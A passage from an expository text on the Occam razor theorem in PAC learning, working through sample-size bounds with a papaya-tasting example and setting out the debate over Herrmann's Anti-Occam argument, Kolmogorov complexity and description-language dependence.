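The only change is that the class H_m may grow with the sample size m, and the guarantee holds as long as ln|H_m| grows more slowly than m.

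For conjunctions over 20 features, ln(3^20) is about 22.0, and for 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives (22.0 + 3.0)/0.1, so about 250 examples are enough for a true risk of at most 10%. The formula is somewhat loose, as the exact expression |H_m|(1 − ε)^m shows. A given bad conjunction fits all 250 examples with probability at most 0.9^250, or about 4 in a trillion. Multiplying this by the 3.5 billion conjunctions bounds the failure probability at about 1.3%, well below the 5% allowed.

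The 250 examples cover at most 250 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of features, but they are enough because the hypotheses are restricted to conjunctions. If the true rule could be any assignment of labels to the combinations, there would be 2^1,048,576 hypotheses, and the formula would require about 7.3 million examples, several times the number of combinations.

### The step where length enters

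To derive the description-length version, suppose that every hypothesis the method returns has at most B bits. Fewer than 2^(B+1) bit strings are that short, so H_m has fewer than 2^(B+1) members. With this number in place of |H_m|, the cardinality version becomes

m ≥ (ln 2 / ε)(B + 1 + log₂(1/δ))

Juba and Basich (2015) prove the theorem in this form in the lecture notes *Lecture 6*. For conjunctions described in 32 bits, it gives about 259 examples, slightly more than before because the count includes strings that don't encode a conjunction. At 10% error, each additional bit of description requires about seven more examples, so the description must be less than about a seventh as long as the list of labels.

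The proof uses length only to count the short strings. A bad hypothesis is consistent with the sample with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, whether it is three bits long or 30.

For an Occam algorithm, the limit B itself grows with the sample, as (n·size(c))^β · m^α. The requirement that m exceed a multiple of B/ε becomes a requirement on m^(1−α), and solving for m gives Kearns and Vazirani's form of the theorem. For some constant a, it is enough that

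m ≥ a( (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + ((n·size(c))^β / ε)^(1/(1−α)) )

The second term grows rapidly as compression weakens, because its exponent is 1/(1 − α). If the quantity inside the inner brackets is 100, the term is 10,000 for α = 0.5 but 10^20 for α = 0.9. As α approaches 1, the description becomes nearly as long as the data and the guarantee disappears.

The theorem also helps in designing learning methods, because it reduces the statistical part of the problem to counting hypotheses. Kearns and Vazirani apply it to decision lists, which are chains of rules such as "if bruised, then bad; otherwise, if yellow, then tasty; otherwise bad". The method looks for a literal that is true of some examples in the sample, all with the same label. It adds the corresponding rule to the list, removes those examples and repeats. Such a literal always exists, because the first condition in the true list that applies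 to any remaining example meets this requirement. There are at most 2 · 4^20 · 20! decision lists over 20 features, so by the cardinality version of the theorem, about 740 examples are enough for the same 10% error and 95% confidence.

### Conjunctions with few relevant features

The number of examples needed to learn a conjunction grows in proportion to the number of features, even if most of them are irrelevant. With 1,000 features, the elimination method needs about 11,000 examples by the formula above. If the true rule has only three literals, a method that always returns the shortest conjunction that fits the examples would never return a longer one. It would therefore choose from about 1.3 billion conjunctions, and 240 examples would be enough.

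Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, showed that finding this shortest conjunction is NP-hard. The task is equivalent to set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. Haussler instead used the greedy method for set cover, which at each step picks the set with the most uncovered elements.

In Kearns and Vazirani's presentation, the algorithm first runs the elimination method, which leaves a long conjunction that fits the sample. If literals are removed, the conjunction still accepts every tasty papaya in the sample, because there are fewer conditions to meet. The remaining literals only have to exclude all the bad papayas in the sample. Each literal excludes the bad papayas for which it is false, and the algorithm repeatedly picks the literal that excludes the most bad papayas not yet excluded.

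All three literals of the true rule are available, and together they exclude every bad papaya. So at each step at least one of them excludes a third or more of the remaining bad papayas, and the greedy choice excludes at least as many. After i steps, at most (2/3)^i · m bad papayas remain. For a true rule with k literals, 1 − 1/k replaces 2/3 in this bound, and after about k ln m steps the bound falls below one, so no bad papayas remain. The algorithm does not need k as an input.

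| Method, for 1,000 features and a true rule of three literals | Most literals it can return | Examples for 10% error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 1,000 | about 11,000 |
| Greedy set cover | 18 | about 1,030 |
| Shortest conjunction that fits (NP-hard to find) | 3 | about 240 |

The greedy method may return a conjunction six times as long as the true rule, but it needs less than a tenth as many examples as elimination. With 20 features, this advantage nearly disappears, because with a sample of 250 the greedy method may return a conjunction of up to 14 literals, and about 70% of all conjunctions over 20 features have 14 or fewer.

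Haussler adds that the guarantee does not depend on how the conjunction was found. With high probability, every sufficiently short conjunction that fits a large enough sample has low true risk, even one found by a lucky guess.

A variant that Kearns and Vazirani credit to Warmuth stops adding literals when the conjunction misclassifies fewer than εm/2 of the bad papayas in the sample. The conjunction then has about k ln(2/ε) literals however large the sample is, or at most eight in the example. The resulting bound grows more slowly, but the constants in Kearns and Vazirani's proof are loose. At 1,000 features, their bound is about 8,500 examples, which is higher than the bound for the version that fits the sample perfectly.

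### The 1989 version

To cover infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues replaced the count by VC dimension in their 1989 paper. They start from a class in which each hypothesis has a size, which can be any positive whole number that grades the hypotheses by complexity. A method that always fits the sample is an Occam algorithm if, for true rules of size at most s and samples of m examples, the set of hypotheses it could return has VC dimension at most

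p(s) · m^α

for some polynomial p and some α with 0 ≤ α < 1.

One of their examples is the class of all finite unions of intervals on a line. Suppose a papaya is tasty if its hardness lies in one of several separate bands. The learning method sorts the sample by hardness and draws one interval around each unbroken run of tasty papayas. The resulting rule fits the sample with the fewest possible intervals, so it never uses more intervals than the true rule.

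The class as a whole has infinite VC dimension, like the sine class, so no single sample size is enough for every rule in it. But unions of at most s intervals have VC dimension 2s. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the paper's bound gives about 2,250 examples if the true rule has two intervals and about 4,500 if it has four. The class is therefore learnable in a weaker sense that lets the sample size depend on the size of the true rule.

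The proof follows the same pattern as before, with labellings in place of hypotheses. For any class with growth function G, the probability that some hypothesis fits all m examples and still has true risk above ε is at most

2 · G(2m) · 2^(−εm/2)

Sauer's lemma bounds log₂ G(2m) by d log₂(2em/d) for a class of VC dimension d, once 2m exceeds d. If d is p(s)·m^α, this bound grows roughly as m^α log m, which is eventually much smaller than εm/2, so the probability of failure goes to zero.

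The version for strings is a special case, because the hypotheses with descriptions of at most B bits form a class of VC dimension at most B. In general, the size of a hypothesis serves only to divide the class into subclasses, so it need not be a length. The VC dimension of a subclass determines how much data the method needs. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that the choice of size is a real restriction, because for many classes no natural measure is known to keep the VC dimension of the subclasses bounded by a polynomial in s.

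Blumer and colleagues also show that a method can learn without finding the simplest hypothesis. Finding the fewest axis-parallel rectangles in the plane whose union fits a sample of m points is NP-hard. If the true rule is a union of s such rectangles, the greedy method finds a union of at most s ln m + 1 that fits the sample. The VC dimension of unions of that many rectangles grows only slightly faster than s ln m, so the greedy method is an Occam algorithm.

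### Whether every learnable class has an Occam algorithm

The theorem shows that a class is learnable if it has an Occam algorithm. The 1989 paper listed the converse as an open problem, and Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt solved much of it in 1990. In the journal version of *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt (1992) prove that learnability implies an Occam algorithm for classes that are closed under exception lists. A class has this property if one can efficiently change any hypothesis in it into another hypothesis in the class with the labels reversed on a given finite list of instances. Decision trees, Boolean formulas and computer programs have this property. Conjunctions generally do not, since "yellow and soft, except for this one papaya" is usually not a conjunction. However, the elimination method already provides an Occam algorithm for conjunctions.

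The construction can use any efficient learning method as a subroutine. It treats the sample as the whole population and gives the method random draws from it. With high probability, the method returns a hypothesis that mislabels at most a fraction ε of the sample. A list of exceptions corrects these errors, so the final hypothesis fits every example.

The last step is to choose ε so that the result is short. A smaller ε means fewer exceptions, but the learning method takes longer and may return a longer hypothesis. The hypothesis cannot be longer than the method's running time, which grows at most as some power k of 1/ε, leaving aside the other quantities. Setting ε = m^(−1/(k+1)) makes the bound on the hypothesis's length, (1/ε)^k, equal to the bound on the number of exceptions, εm, because both are then m^(k/(k+1)). For k = 3 and 10,000 examples, ε is 0.1 and the list has at most 1,000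 exceptions, or 10% of the sample. For 100 million examples, ε is 0.01 and the exceptions make up at most 1% of the sample. In the VC-dimension version, the combined exponent is k(k + 2)/(k + 1)², or 15/16 for k = 3, which is still below 1. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that the version for description length needs a stronger closure condition.

In *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail (2023) found a mismatch between this result and the 1989 definition. Board and Pitt's algorithm takes the size s and the failure probability δ as inputs, and the limit on the complexity of its output grows with 1/δ. The 1989 definition doesn't allow the limit to depend on δ. To fix this, Keinath-Esmail replaces both inputs with a single number y, calculated from the sample size and the learning method's running time, and runs the method with size y and failure probability 1/y. For a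 large enough sample, y exceeds s + 1/δ, so the original guarantee still applies. Keinath-Esmail then treats y as a polynomial in s, but y also grows with the sample, and the paper gives no reason why the limit on complexity still grows more slowly than m.

Board and Pitt interpret their result as an equivalence between learning and data compression for many classes. The compression in their construction comes from the short running time of an efficient method, which limits the length of its hypothesis, and from the small number of errors left to correct, rather than from a search for a short hypothesis. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore conclude that the converse shows only that Occam algorithms are available for these classes, not that they learn better than other methods.

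### What the authors claimed about Occam's razor

In the 1989 paper, Blumer and colleagues describe the theorem as "based on the principle of preferring the simpler hypothesis". They write that it is "provably sufficient" to choose the simplest hypothesis that explains the data for unions of intervals and for a similar example with polygons. Both statements concern what is enough for learning, so other methods might do as well. Kearns and Vazirani go further and call the theorem "a formal justification of the Occam principle, albeit in a restricted setting". The restrictions include independent examples from a fixed distribution and labels without errors, although Kearns and Vazirani note that later work extended the result to several kinds of noisy data.

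Later researchers disagree about how much such remarks matter. In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi take the link with compression seriously enough to restate the theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard the passages on Occam's razor in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose", meant to give a technical result a broader context. They note that the paper built on work from 1978 in which Pearl had already denied that simplicity makes a hypothesis more credible.

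## Long rules that carry the same guarantee as short ones

Pearl's 1978 paper contains both an argument for short hypotheses and the main objection to it. As Sterkenburg recounts, Pearl defines a language as a set of sentences and an interpretation function that maps each sentence to a hypothesis. Each sentence has a complexity, which can reflect either how it is written or how much work it takes to compute the hypothesis. The hypotheses that have a sentence of complexity c or less form what Pearl calls a complexity-bounded sublanguage. A lower limit c leaves fewer hypotheses, so a good fit to the sample is better evidence for the one chosen.

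Pearl concludes that credibility and simplicity are correlated, but adds that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any other sublanguage with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. More precisely, the results depend on the number of ways the hypotheses can label the sample, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had also counted.

There are 9,921 conjunctions of at most three literals over 20 papaya features. By the cardinality version of the Occam theorem, a method that always finds one of these that fits the sample needs about 122 examples for 10% error at 95% confidence. If they are replaced with 9,921 conjunctions of 20 literals each, the formula still gives 122, because the only property of the hypotheses it uses is their number.

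The class of long rules is less useful, however. A conjunction with 20 literals accepts exactly one combination of features, so no long rule fits a sample containing two tasty papayas whose features differ. The theorem limits the chance that a bad rule in the class fits the sample, but it does not ensure that any rule fits. Much of the later dispute is about the need for a rule that fits.

### Shalizi's list of enormous rules

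In a more extreme example, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*) numbers all classification rules in a fixed order. For a sample of n data points, he keeps only the rules whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n.

With 100 data points there are 25 such rules. A rule with a true risk of at least 10% labels all 100 correctly with probability at most 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the 25 rules has a true risk that high and still labels every point correctly is below 0.0007. With 200 data points there are 46 rules, and the bound falls to about 3 in 100 million.

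Nearly all of these rules are extremely long. If every bit string expresses a rule and the list runs from shorter strings to longer ones, the string for rule number N has about log₂ N bits.

| Prime m | Number of the rule | Length of its string |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 bits |
| 3 | about 7.6 trillion | 42 bits |
| 5 | has 2,185 digits | 7,256 bits |
| 7 | has 695,975 digits | about 2.3 million bits |
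| 11 | has about 300 billion digits | about 987 billion bits |
| 97 | has about 10^193 digits | about 3 × 10^193 bits |

The last string has far more bits than the observable universe has atoms, but its rule has the same guarantee as the four-bit rule at the top. Shalizi adds that the primes are not essential, since a random set of about the same density would work too. He accepts the theorem and considers short description a reasonable, if language-dependent, definition of simplicity. In his view, the proof works because there are few short rules, and a class of elaborate rules can be just as small if they all follow one particular style.

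### Short rules are few, but few rules need not be short

In any fixed description language, a class of short hypotheses must be small, because there are few short bit strings. But a small class need not contain short hypotheses. If the language has no upper limit on description length, every hypothesis in a class of N can be longer than any given length, even if N is 1. The learning guarantee depends on N, so it holds for such a class too.

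Sterkenburg finds the same objection in Tom Mitchell's 1997 machine learning textbook and in Domingos's 1999 critique of Occam's razor. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos (2000) extended the objection from the hypothesis class to how a method searches it. He cited evidence that methods which deliberately produce more complex models usually do better than the razor. He argued that the razor does poorly largely because it leaves out how a method finds its hypothesis, since complexity penalties are effectively set as if the method searched the whole class.

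Suppose the newcomer picks 50 rules from a class of 2^40 before tasting anything and tries no others. If one of them fits, about 70 examples are enough for 10% error at 95% confidence, whereas a search through the whole class would need about 310. Both searches might return the same rule, with the same description length. If the search depends on the data, the number of rules must include every rule the method could have returned on some sample, not just those it tried on this one.

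Sterkenburg considers whether a natural measure of simplicity could restore the connection. In many practical problems, the hypotheses that people regard as simple form classes of low capacity, which could help explain why preferring simple hypotheses often works. He denies that this would justify the preference, because nothing in the theory requires simple hypotheses to belong to small classes or complex ones to large classes.

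### Herrmann's Anti-Occam theorem

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann formalises the objection as a theorem. He argues that Blumer and colleagues' result does not support the razor, because a very similar result would support the opposite principle of favouring complex hypotheses. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for learnability in Valiant's sense.

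Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain that an Occam algorithm effectively chooses from the C simplest hypotheses, where C depends on the algorithm's limit on description length. Herrmann's Anti-Occam algorithm chooses from the C most complex hypotheses over n features. Both algorithms need the same number of examples because the proof of the Occam theorem uses only the number of hypotheses, C.

The two theorems are compatible because each gives only a sufficient condition for learning. They seem to conflict when someone takes either condition as advice to prefer one kind of hypothesis.

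An Anti-Occam algorithm must also find a rule that fits the sample, but the true rule may not be among the C most complex ones. Herrmann therefore assumes a similarity property, meaning that the restricted class always contains a hypothesis close enough to the true rule to fit the sample. He argues that Occam algorithms need this property too, because no one knows in advance whether the true rule is in the restricted class. In a conference abstract with the same title, he calls it "the unstated assumption that is doing most of the work".

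The similarity property is a strong assumption because it limits the capacity of the class of possible true rules. Suppose that, for every possible true rule, one of the C hypotheses labels all of a given set of m instances correctly. Two true rules that label the instances differently then need different hypotheses, so the possible true rules produce at most C labellings. If C is below 2^m, they cannot shatter the m instances.

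The class of conjunctions with 20 literals does not have the property, since two different tasty papayas rule out all its members.

Other classes of long rules do much better. One such class adds the same exception to each of the 9,921 conjunctions with at most three literals, reversing the rule's label for one particular combination of all 20 features. This makes every rule's description longer, at least in a language that writes the exception out. If all combinations are equally likely, a sample of 122 papayas has only about a 0.012% chance of including one with the exceptional combination. If it includes none, each long rule fits the sample exactly when its short counterpart does. The true risks of the two rules differ by about one in a million. Learning with the long rules therefore works practically as well as with the short ones. It could fail if the exceptional combination were common,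 so the success of this class depends on the distribution.

### Whether there is a most complex rule

Keinath-Esmail and Louis first object that an Anti-Occam class may not exist. A hypothesis can have infinitely many expressions, such as "yellow", "yellow and yellow" and so on, so there may be no longest one. Considering only the shortest expression of each hypothesis solves this problem. There are finitely many possible rules over n yes-or-no features, 2^(2^n) in total, so at least one has the greatest description length.

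They answer that finding the shortest expression is NP-hard for some classes, so an Anti-Occam algorithm that relied on it might not be efficient. They also point out that the 1987 paper allows hypotheses to accept inputs of any length. The class then has infinitely many members and no most complex one.

The point about NP-hardness concerns computing time, which does not affect the number of examples needed. The point about inputs of any length is correct but applies only to that way of setting up the problem. In a comment added to his note, Shalizi says he sympathizes with much of their paper but doubts that they are fair to Herrmann on this issue. Anti-Occam algorithms seem to him well defined but dependent on how one represents the hypotheses, and he notes that Occam algorithms depend on this too.

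Whether there is a most complex rule matters little, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves accept. Herrmann's general argument requires only a small class chosen on grounds other than simplicity, and Shalizi's 25 rules form such a class either way.

### How to include the true rule

The more important reply is that the 1987 definition of an Occam algorithm guarantees realizability. The length limit is never below the description length of the true rule, so the class always contains that rule and the algorithm needs no similarity assumption. A small class chosen in some other way contains the true rule, or a good approximation to it, only by luck or because someone had relevant knowledge.

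Keinath-Esmail and Louis illustrate this with a deliberately strange example. Suppose someone knows that the number of the true rule is the nth Ramanujan prime multiplied by the first non-zero digit of ζ(n + 2), for some unknown n. The Ramanujan primes are a sparse sequence that begins 2, 11, 17, 29, and ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The digit is always 1, so the multiplication changes nothing. A method that tries only rules whose numbers have this form and are at most m will learn from few examples, but no one without this knowledge would think to use it.

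The example understates their point, because rules with such low numbers are short anyway. Only ten of the first 100 rules are numbered with Ramanujan primes. For 10% error at 95% confidence, choosing from those ten takes about 53 examples, while choosing from all 100 takes only about 76.

Special knowledge reduces the number of examples needed far more with Shalizi's numbers. Suppose the true rule is number 5^(5^5), with a description length of 7,256 bits. A learner who knows that the rule's number has the form m^(m^m), for a prime m up to 100, needs about 62 examples, compared with about 50,000 by the description-length formula for one who knows only that the rule has at most 7,256 bits.

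Knowing that the true rule is long barely helps. Excluding the rules over 20 features that can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer leaves nearly all of them, so a learner still needs about 7.3 million examples. A learner who knows instead that the true rule has at most 1,000 bits needs only about 7,000. Keinath-Esmail and Louis use a similar calculation to show that an Anti-Occam algorithm can't efficiently learn all Boolean rules above a minimum length. Short and long rules do differ in this respect, but this difference too comes from how many there are of each.

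The newcomer usually does not know the length of the true rule, but can try the shortest rules first, then longer ones, and stop at the first that fits. In the realizable case the true rule fits every sample, so the search never goes beyond the true rule's length. The number of examples needed still depends on that length. For Keinath-Esmail and Louis, the practical advantage of simplicity is that a search by length has a lowest value to start from and eventually reaches every rule the language can express.

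They say that any other discrete parameter with an obvious lowest value would also work, but the hypotheses at each level must also have limited capacity. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth more reliably than choosing the one whose statement has the fewest letters "e". The number of e's is discrete and has a minimum of zero, but infinitely many statements contain none, so the first level could already have infinite capacity. Length in bits limits the capacity of each level because there are finitely many strings of each length.

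The same guarantee holds for a numbered list of rules in any order. If the true rule is number k and the method returns the first rule on the list that fits, it chooses from at most k rules and needs about (ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Suppose the list puts Shalizi's 25 rules first and orders the rest by length. The rule that would have been number 1,000 by length alone is now at most number 1,025, and the number of examples needed rises by less than one.

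However, the order can't be completely reversed. A commenter in the online discussion *is simplicity truth indicative* points out that there is a simplest hypothesis but no most complex one, just as there is no largest whole number. Every rule on an infinite list has a finite position, so all the rules below a given length have appeared by some point, and every later rule is at least that long. Any ordering therefore favours short rules in the long run, but that point may come after 25 long rules or after 2^1000 of them. With a realistic sample, a method might never get past the long rules at the beginning.

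### Where the two sides agree

Herrmann and his critics agree that the Occam theorem gives no reason to think a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be accurate. Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote Pearl's remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They also cite a 1992 paper by Manfred Warmuth, who helped prove the 1987 theorem, and David Helmbold. In it, Warmuth and Helmbold describe Occam algorithms as using a "small" class and do not mention simplicity. In the sequel to his 2024 paper, Sterkenburg writes that no one had yet successfully justified the razor from statistical learning theory, and he offers his own justification in terms of classes.

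Keinath-Esmail and Louis still disagree with Herrmann about how useful simplicity is in practice. They consider searching in order of length a sensible default when little is known about the problem, while Herrmann emphasizes that the method also needs an assumption about the available hypotheses. These positions are compatible, because a default order can be convenient without making the rules tried first more credible.

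### Short names for the members of any small class

Another reply is that every hypothesis in a small class has a short name. If we fix a class of N hypotheses in advance, we can number its members using only about log₂ N bits each. In *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani rely on this idea when they treat the size of a class and the length of its typical members as equivalent measures of succinctness.

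Leuenberger (2024), in *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, asked Ming Li whether the version of the theorem in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, which Li co-wrote, escapes Herrmann's criticism. Li replied that he was not sure what the argument was. He added that if it favours a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because there are not many of them. In his view, the Anti-Occam construction leads back to the idea behind the original proof.

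Li's reply works for Shalizi's 25 rules. A short program can calculate 97^(97^97), produce the astronomically long bit string with that number and run it as a rule. No actual computer could finish running this program, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time and memory. Li's reply also works if Herrmann's most complex hypotheses are those with the longest minimal formulas. A program can list all rules over n features, sort them by the length of their shortest formula and pick the kth from the end. For large n, this program is far shorter than that rule's shortest formula.

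A small class can consist entirely of rules with long descriptions. Suppose someone fills in 1,024 tables by tossing coins, with each table giving a label to every one of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 features. By the finite-class formula, about 100 examples are enough for 10% error at 95% confidence if one of the tables is the true rule, compared with 250 for the class of all conjunctions. But in any language fixed before the coin tosses, the chance that even one table has a description more than 40 bits shorter than its full list of labels is below one in a billion. Every table therefore almost certainly takes more than a million bits to describe.

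Once the tables exist, ten bits are enough to pick one out, but only for someone who has the whole collection, which takes up about 1.07 billion bits. In a fixed general-purpose language, the description length of a member of a class is at most

(bits to describe the class) + (about log₂ N bits for the index) + (a constant)

Li's conclusion requires the first term to be small. It is small for Shalizi's primes and enormous for the random tables. The learning guarantee depends only on N, so it does not include this term.

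The index must also be fixed before the data arrive. Otherwise, someone could memorize the sample in a table, give the table a one-bit name and call it a short hypothesis. The finite-class bound already requires the class to be fixed in advance, so the index does not strengthen the guarantee.

The reply preserves the link between learning and compression. Two people who both own the 1,024 tables can communicate the labels of 100 papayas in ten bits whenever one of the tables fits. But the claim that good learners return short hypotheses then holds only because length is measured relative to the class. The printed table with a million entries has a name of zero bits if it is the only hypothesis in its class, because no index is needed. In a larger class, all members can have names of equal length, so Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer one to another. It can still be read as advice to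 fix a small class in advance, but that advice concerns the capacity of the class.

A language chosen without reference to the class would give the razor more content, because some rules would then be long even if they belonged to a small class. Such a language also has a practical advantage. With 40 features instead of 20, a single random table would take about 137 gigabytes, while a conjunction with three literals would still fit on one line. Using a class on a computer requires a compact way to specify its members, even though the number of examples needed does not depend on how compactly they are specified.

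## One hypothesis in two description languages

The finite-class bound and the Occam theorem give every hypothesis in a class the same guarantee, whatever its length. Chapter 7 of *Understanding Machine Learning* derives a bound in which each hypothesis has its own error term, and a shorter description means a smaller term. Which hypotheses are short depends on the description language, so the bound does not give a language-independent reason to prefer one hypothesis over another.

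### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The finite-class bound divides the allowed failure probability δ equally, so each of N hypotheses gets a share of δ/N. Unequal shares work too. A weight function assigns a positive number w(h) to each hypothesis h before anyone sees the data, and the weights sum to at most one. Let h have the share w(h)·δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap between its empirical error E(h) and its true risk R(h) is then at most

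√( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

except with probability w(h)·δ. The shares sum to at most δ, so by the union bound all the limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Equal weights of 1/N give the finite-class formula. Unequal weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, can also cover an infinite list of hypotheses. Hypotheses far down the list then have tiny weights and large error terms.

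Description lengths are a convenient source of weights. A hypothesis h whose description d(h) is |d(h)| bits long gets the weight w(h) = 2^−|d(h)|. These weights must sum to at most 1, which fails if every bit string is a description. The two one-bit strings contribute 1/2 each, and the four two-bit strings add another 1. The textbook therefore requires a prefix-free language, in which no description is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a language, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

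Kraft's inequality is the theorem that the weights of a prefix-free language sum to at most one. To prove it, we toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1 for each toss until the string is one of the descriptions. A description of k bits comes up with probability 2^−k, because no shorter description is a prefix of it and so the tossing cannot end early. Only one description can come up, so these probabilities sum to at most one.

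Since ln(1/w(h)) is |d(h)|·ln 2, the error term of h becomes

√( (|d(h)|·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error term is about 0.094 for a 20-bit hypothesis and about 0.267 for a 200-bit hypothesis. The 20-bit term is the same as the term for every member of a class of 2^20 hypotheses.

The bound suggests a learning rule: choose the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical error and error term. The textbook calls this rule minimum description length, although refined methods of the same name measure whole classes instead. The rule is a special case of structural risk minimization, which in general also penalizes the capacity of subclasses. Here each subclass contains a single hypothesis and has VC dimension 0, so, as Sterkenburg notes, capacity does not affect the comparison and only the weights matter. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this kind of weighting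 to methods that pick a hypothesis at random.

The three-step argument for empirical risk minimization also applies here. The true risk of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of any other hypothesis by at most twice the other hypothesis's error term. To come within 0.1 of the true risk of a 20-bit rule, the method needs about 3,510 examples, and for a 200-bit rule, about 28,460. The textbook calls this nonuniform learnability because the sample size depends on the rule the learner wants to match.

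One of the textbook's examples is the class of all classifiers that can be written in C++, where a classifier's description length is the length of its compressed program. For programs of 1,000 bits, about 34,840 examples reduce the error term to 0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that it seems this chapter should have been the last in the book, since such programs probably include everything we can hope to learn in practice. But searching through all programs of up to 1,000 bits would take too long, because there are about 2^1000 of them.

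### Swapping 20 bits for 200

Suppose the newcomer is considering two rules. The plain rule calls a papaya tasty if it is yellow and not bruised. The patchwork rule has a long list of exceptions for particular shades and degrees of softness. In language A, the plain rule takes 20 bits and the patchwork rule takes 200. In language B, the patchwork rule has a short code and the plain rule a long one. Both rules mislabel 10% of a sample of 1,000 papayas.

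| Rule | Length in A | Limit on true risk in A | Length in B | Limit on true risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 bits | 0.194 | 200 bits | 0.367 |
| Patchwork | 200 bits | 0.367 | 20 bits | 0.194 |

The learning rule selects the plain rule in language A and the patchwork rule in language B, although the rules and the papayas are the same. Both guarantees are valid if the newcomer fixed the language before tasting. They are compatible because both give upper limits, so if the true risk of each rule is 0.12, all four limits in the table are correct.

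A newcomer who cannot decide between A and B beforehand can use both by putting a 0 in front of every description in A and a 1 in front of every description in B. The combined language is still prefix-free, and each of the two rules now has a description of 21 bits, one more than its shorter description in A or B. Both error terms are about 0.096, so the patchwork rule no longer has the disadvantage it had in A.

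A language can give any chosen hypothesis a short description, but it can't do this for all of them. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^20 hypotheses can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, though these can be any hypotheses.

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that minimum description length gives "a formal justification" to Occam's razor. After proving the bound, they point out that a hypothesis's length depends on the description language. They imagine switching to a language in which a hypothesis that was long has a string of length 3 and one that was short has a string of length 100,000. With 1,000 examples, the error terms would be about 0.054 and 5.9, and the second is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. They conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound requires the language to be chosen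 before the data are seen.

They describe the choice of a language as a weak form of commitment. Fixing a single hypothesis in advance gives it the small Hoeffding gap of 0.043, while fixing a language spreads the commitment over many hypotheses, with tighter limits for those given more weight. A good language for learning therefore gives short descriptions to accurate rules, but the theorem can't be used to identify one. The guarantee is model-relative because it depends on weights chosen beforehand.

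### Choosing the language after tasting

Suppose again that taste is pure chance. The newcomer tastes 1,000 papayas, no two exactly alike, and records their labels in a table, which has an empirical error of 0. The newcomer then designs a language in which the table's description is the single bit 0 and every other description begins with 1. The language is prefix-free, and the formula gives an error term of about 0.047. This would limit the table's true risk to about 0.047, but its true risk is 0.5. The same procedure would give an equally false limit on every sample.

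The proof fails at the sum of the weights. Any 1,000 papayas have 2^1000 possible tables of labels, and the newcomer's procedure gives a weight of 1/2 to whichever table fits. In effect, every table has weight 1/2, so the weights sum to at least 2^999. The union bound then limits the failure probability only to 2^999·δ, which is too large to be useful.

A language fixed in advance cannot do this. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible labellings can have a description shorter than 990 bits. At 1,000 bits, the error term and therefore the bound for the memorized table are about 0.59, which is above the table's true risk.

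The language can still be chosen after seeing some examples, as long as it does not depend on the ones used to calculate the bound. The newcomer could design the language using 1,000 papayas, then taste another 1,000 to calculate the bound. The table of the first 1,000 would still have a one-bit description, but it would mislabel about half of the second 1,000.

### The subfamily problem

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober encountered a related puzzle in 1994. They had argued that the results behind the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes adjustable parameters, explain why simpler and less ad hoc theories predict better. But after seeing the data, one can pick a single complicated curve that passes through every point and treat it as its own family. That family has no adjustable parameters, so it has the best possible fit and no penalty.

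Sterkenburg translates the problem into structural risk minimization. The learner finds a high-degree polynomial that fits the sample perfectly and then imagines a list of subclasses in which this polynomial is a class by itself. With that list, the method would have chosen the polynomial without giving up any fit. The advice to balance fit against simplicity then seems empty.

This is the same mistake as designing the language after tasting. A one-member class containing that polynomial is legitimate if the learner includes it before tasting, and its guarantee is then as good as that of any other rule with the same weight. But the learner would then have no reason to expect a perfect fit. If taste is pure chance, the probability that a polynomial fixed in advance labels all 1,000 papayas correctly is 1 in 2^1000. Sterkenburg attributes the puzzle to a misunderstanding of guarantees that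 apply before sampling or, more charitably, to such guarantees being counter-intuitive and perhaps of limited use.

According to *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection*, balancing fit against simplicity leads to good inferences only among models that one has a positive reason to consider, independently of the current data. This condition is stricter than learning theory requires, because the weighted bound covers even a polynomial that the learner picked at random before sampling. But a learner with good reasons for considering its hypotheses is more likely to have included one that fits.

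The condition also rules out some general advice that people draw from the theory. According to Sterkenburg, the theory does not imply that a straight boundary is always preferable to a curved one that fits equally well. A particular list of subclasses can build in that preference, but the guarantees also hold for lists that don't.

### Grue and the choice of basic words

It is hard to show from form alone that some languages are more natural than others and that B is an artificial one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Choose some future time t. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds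 first examined after t.

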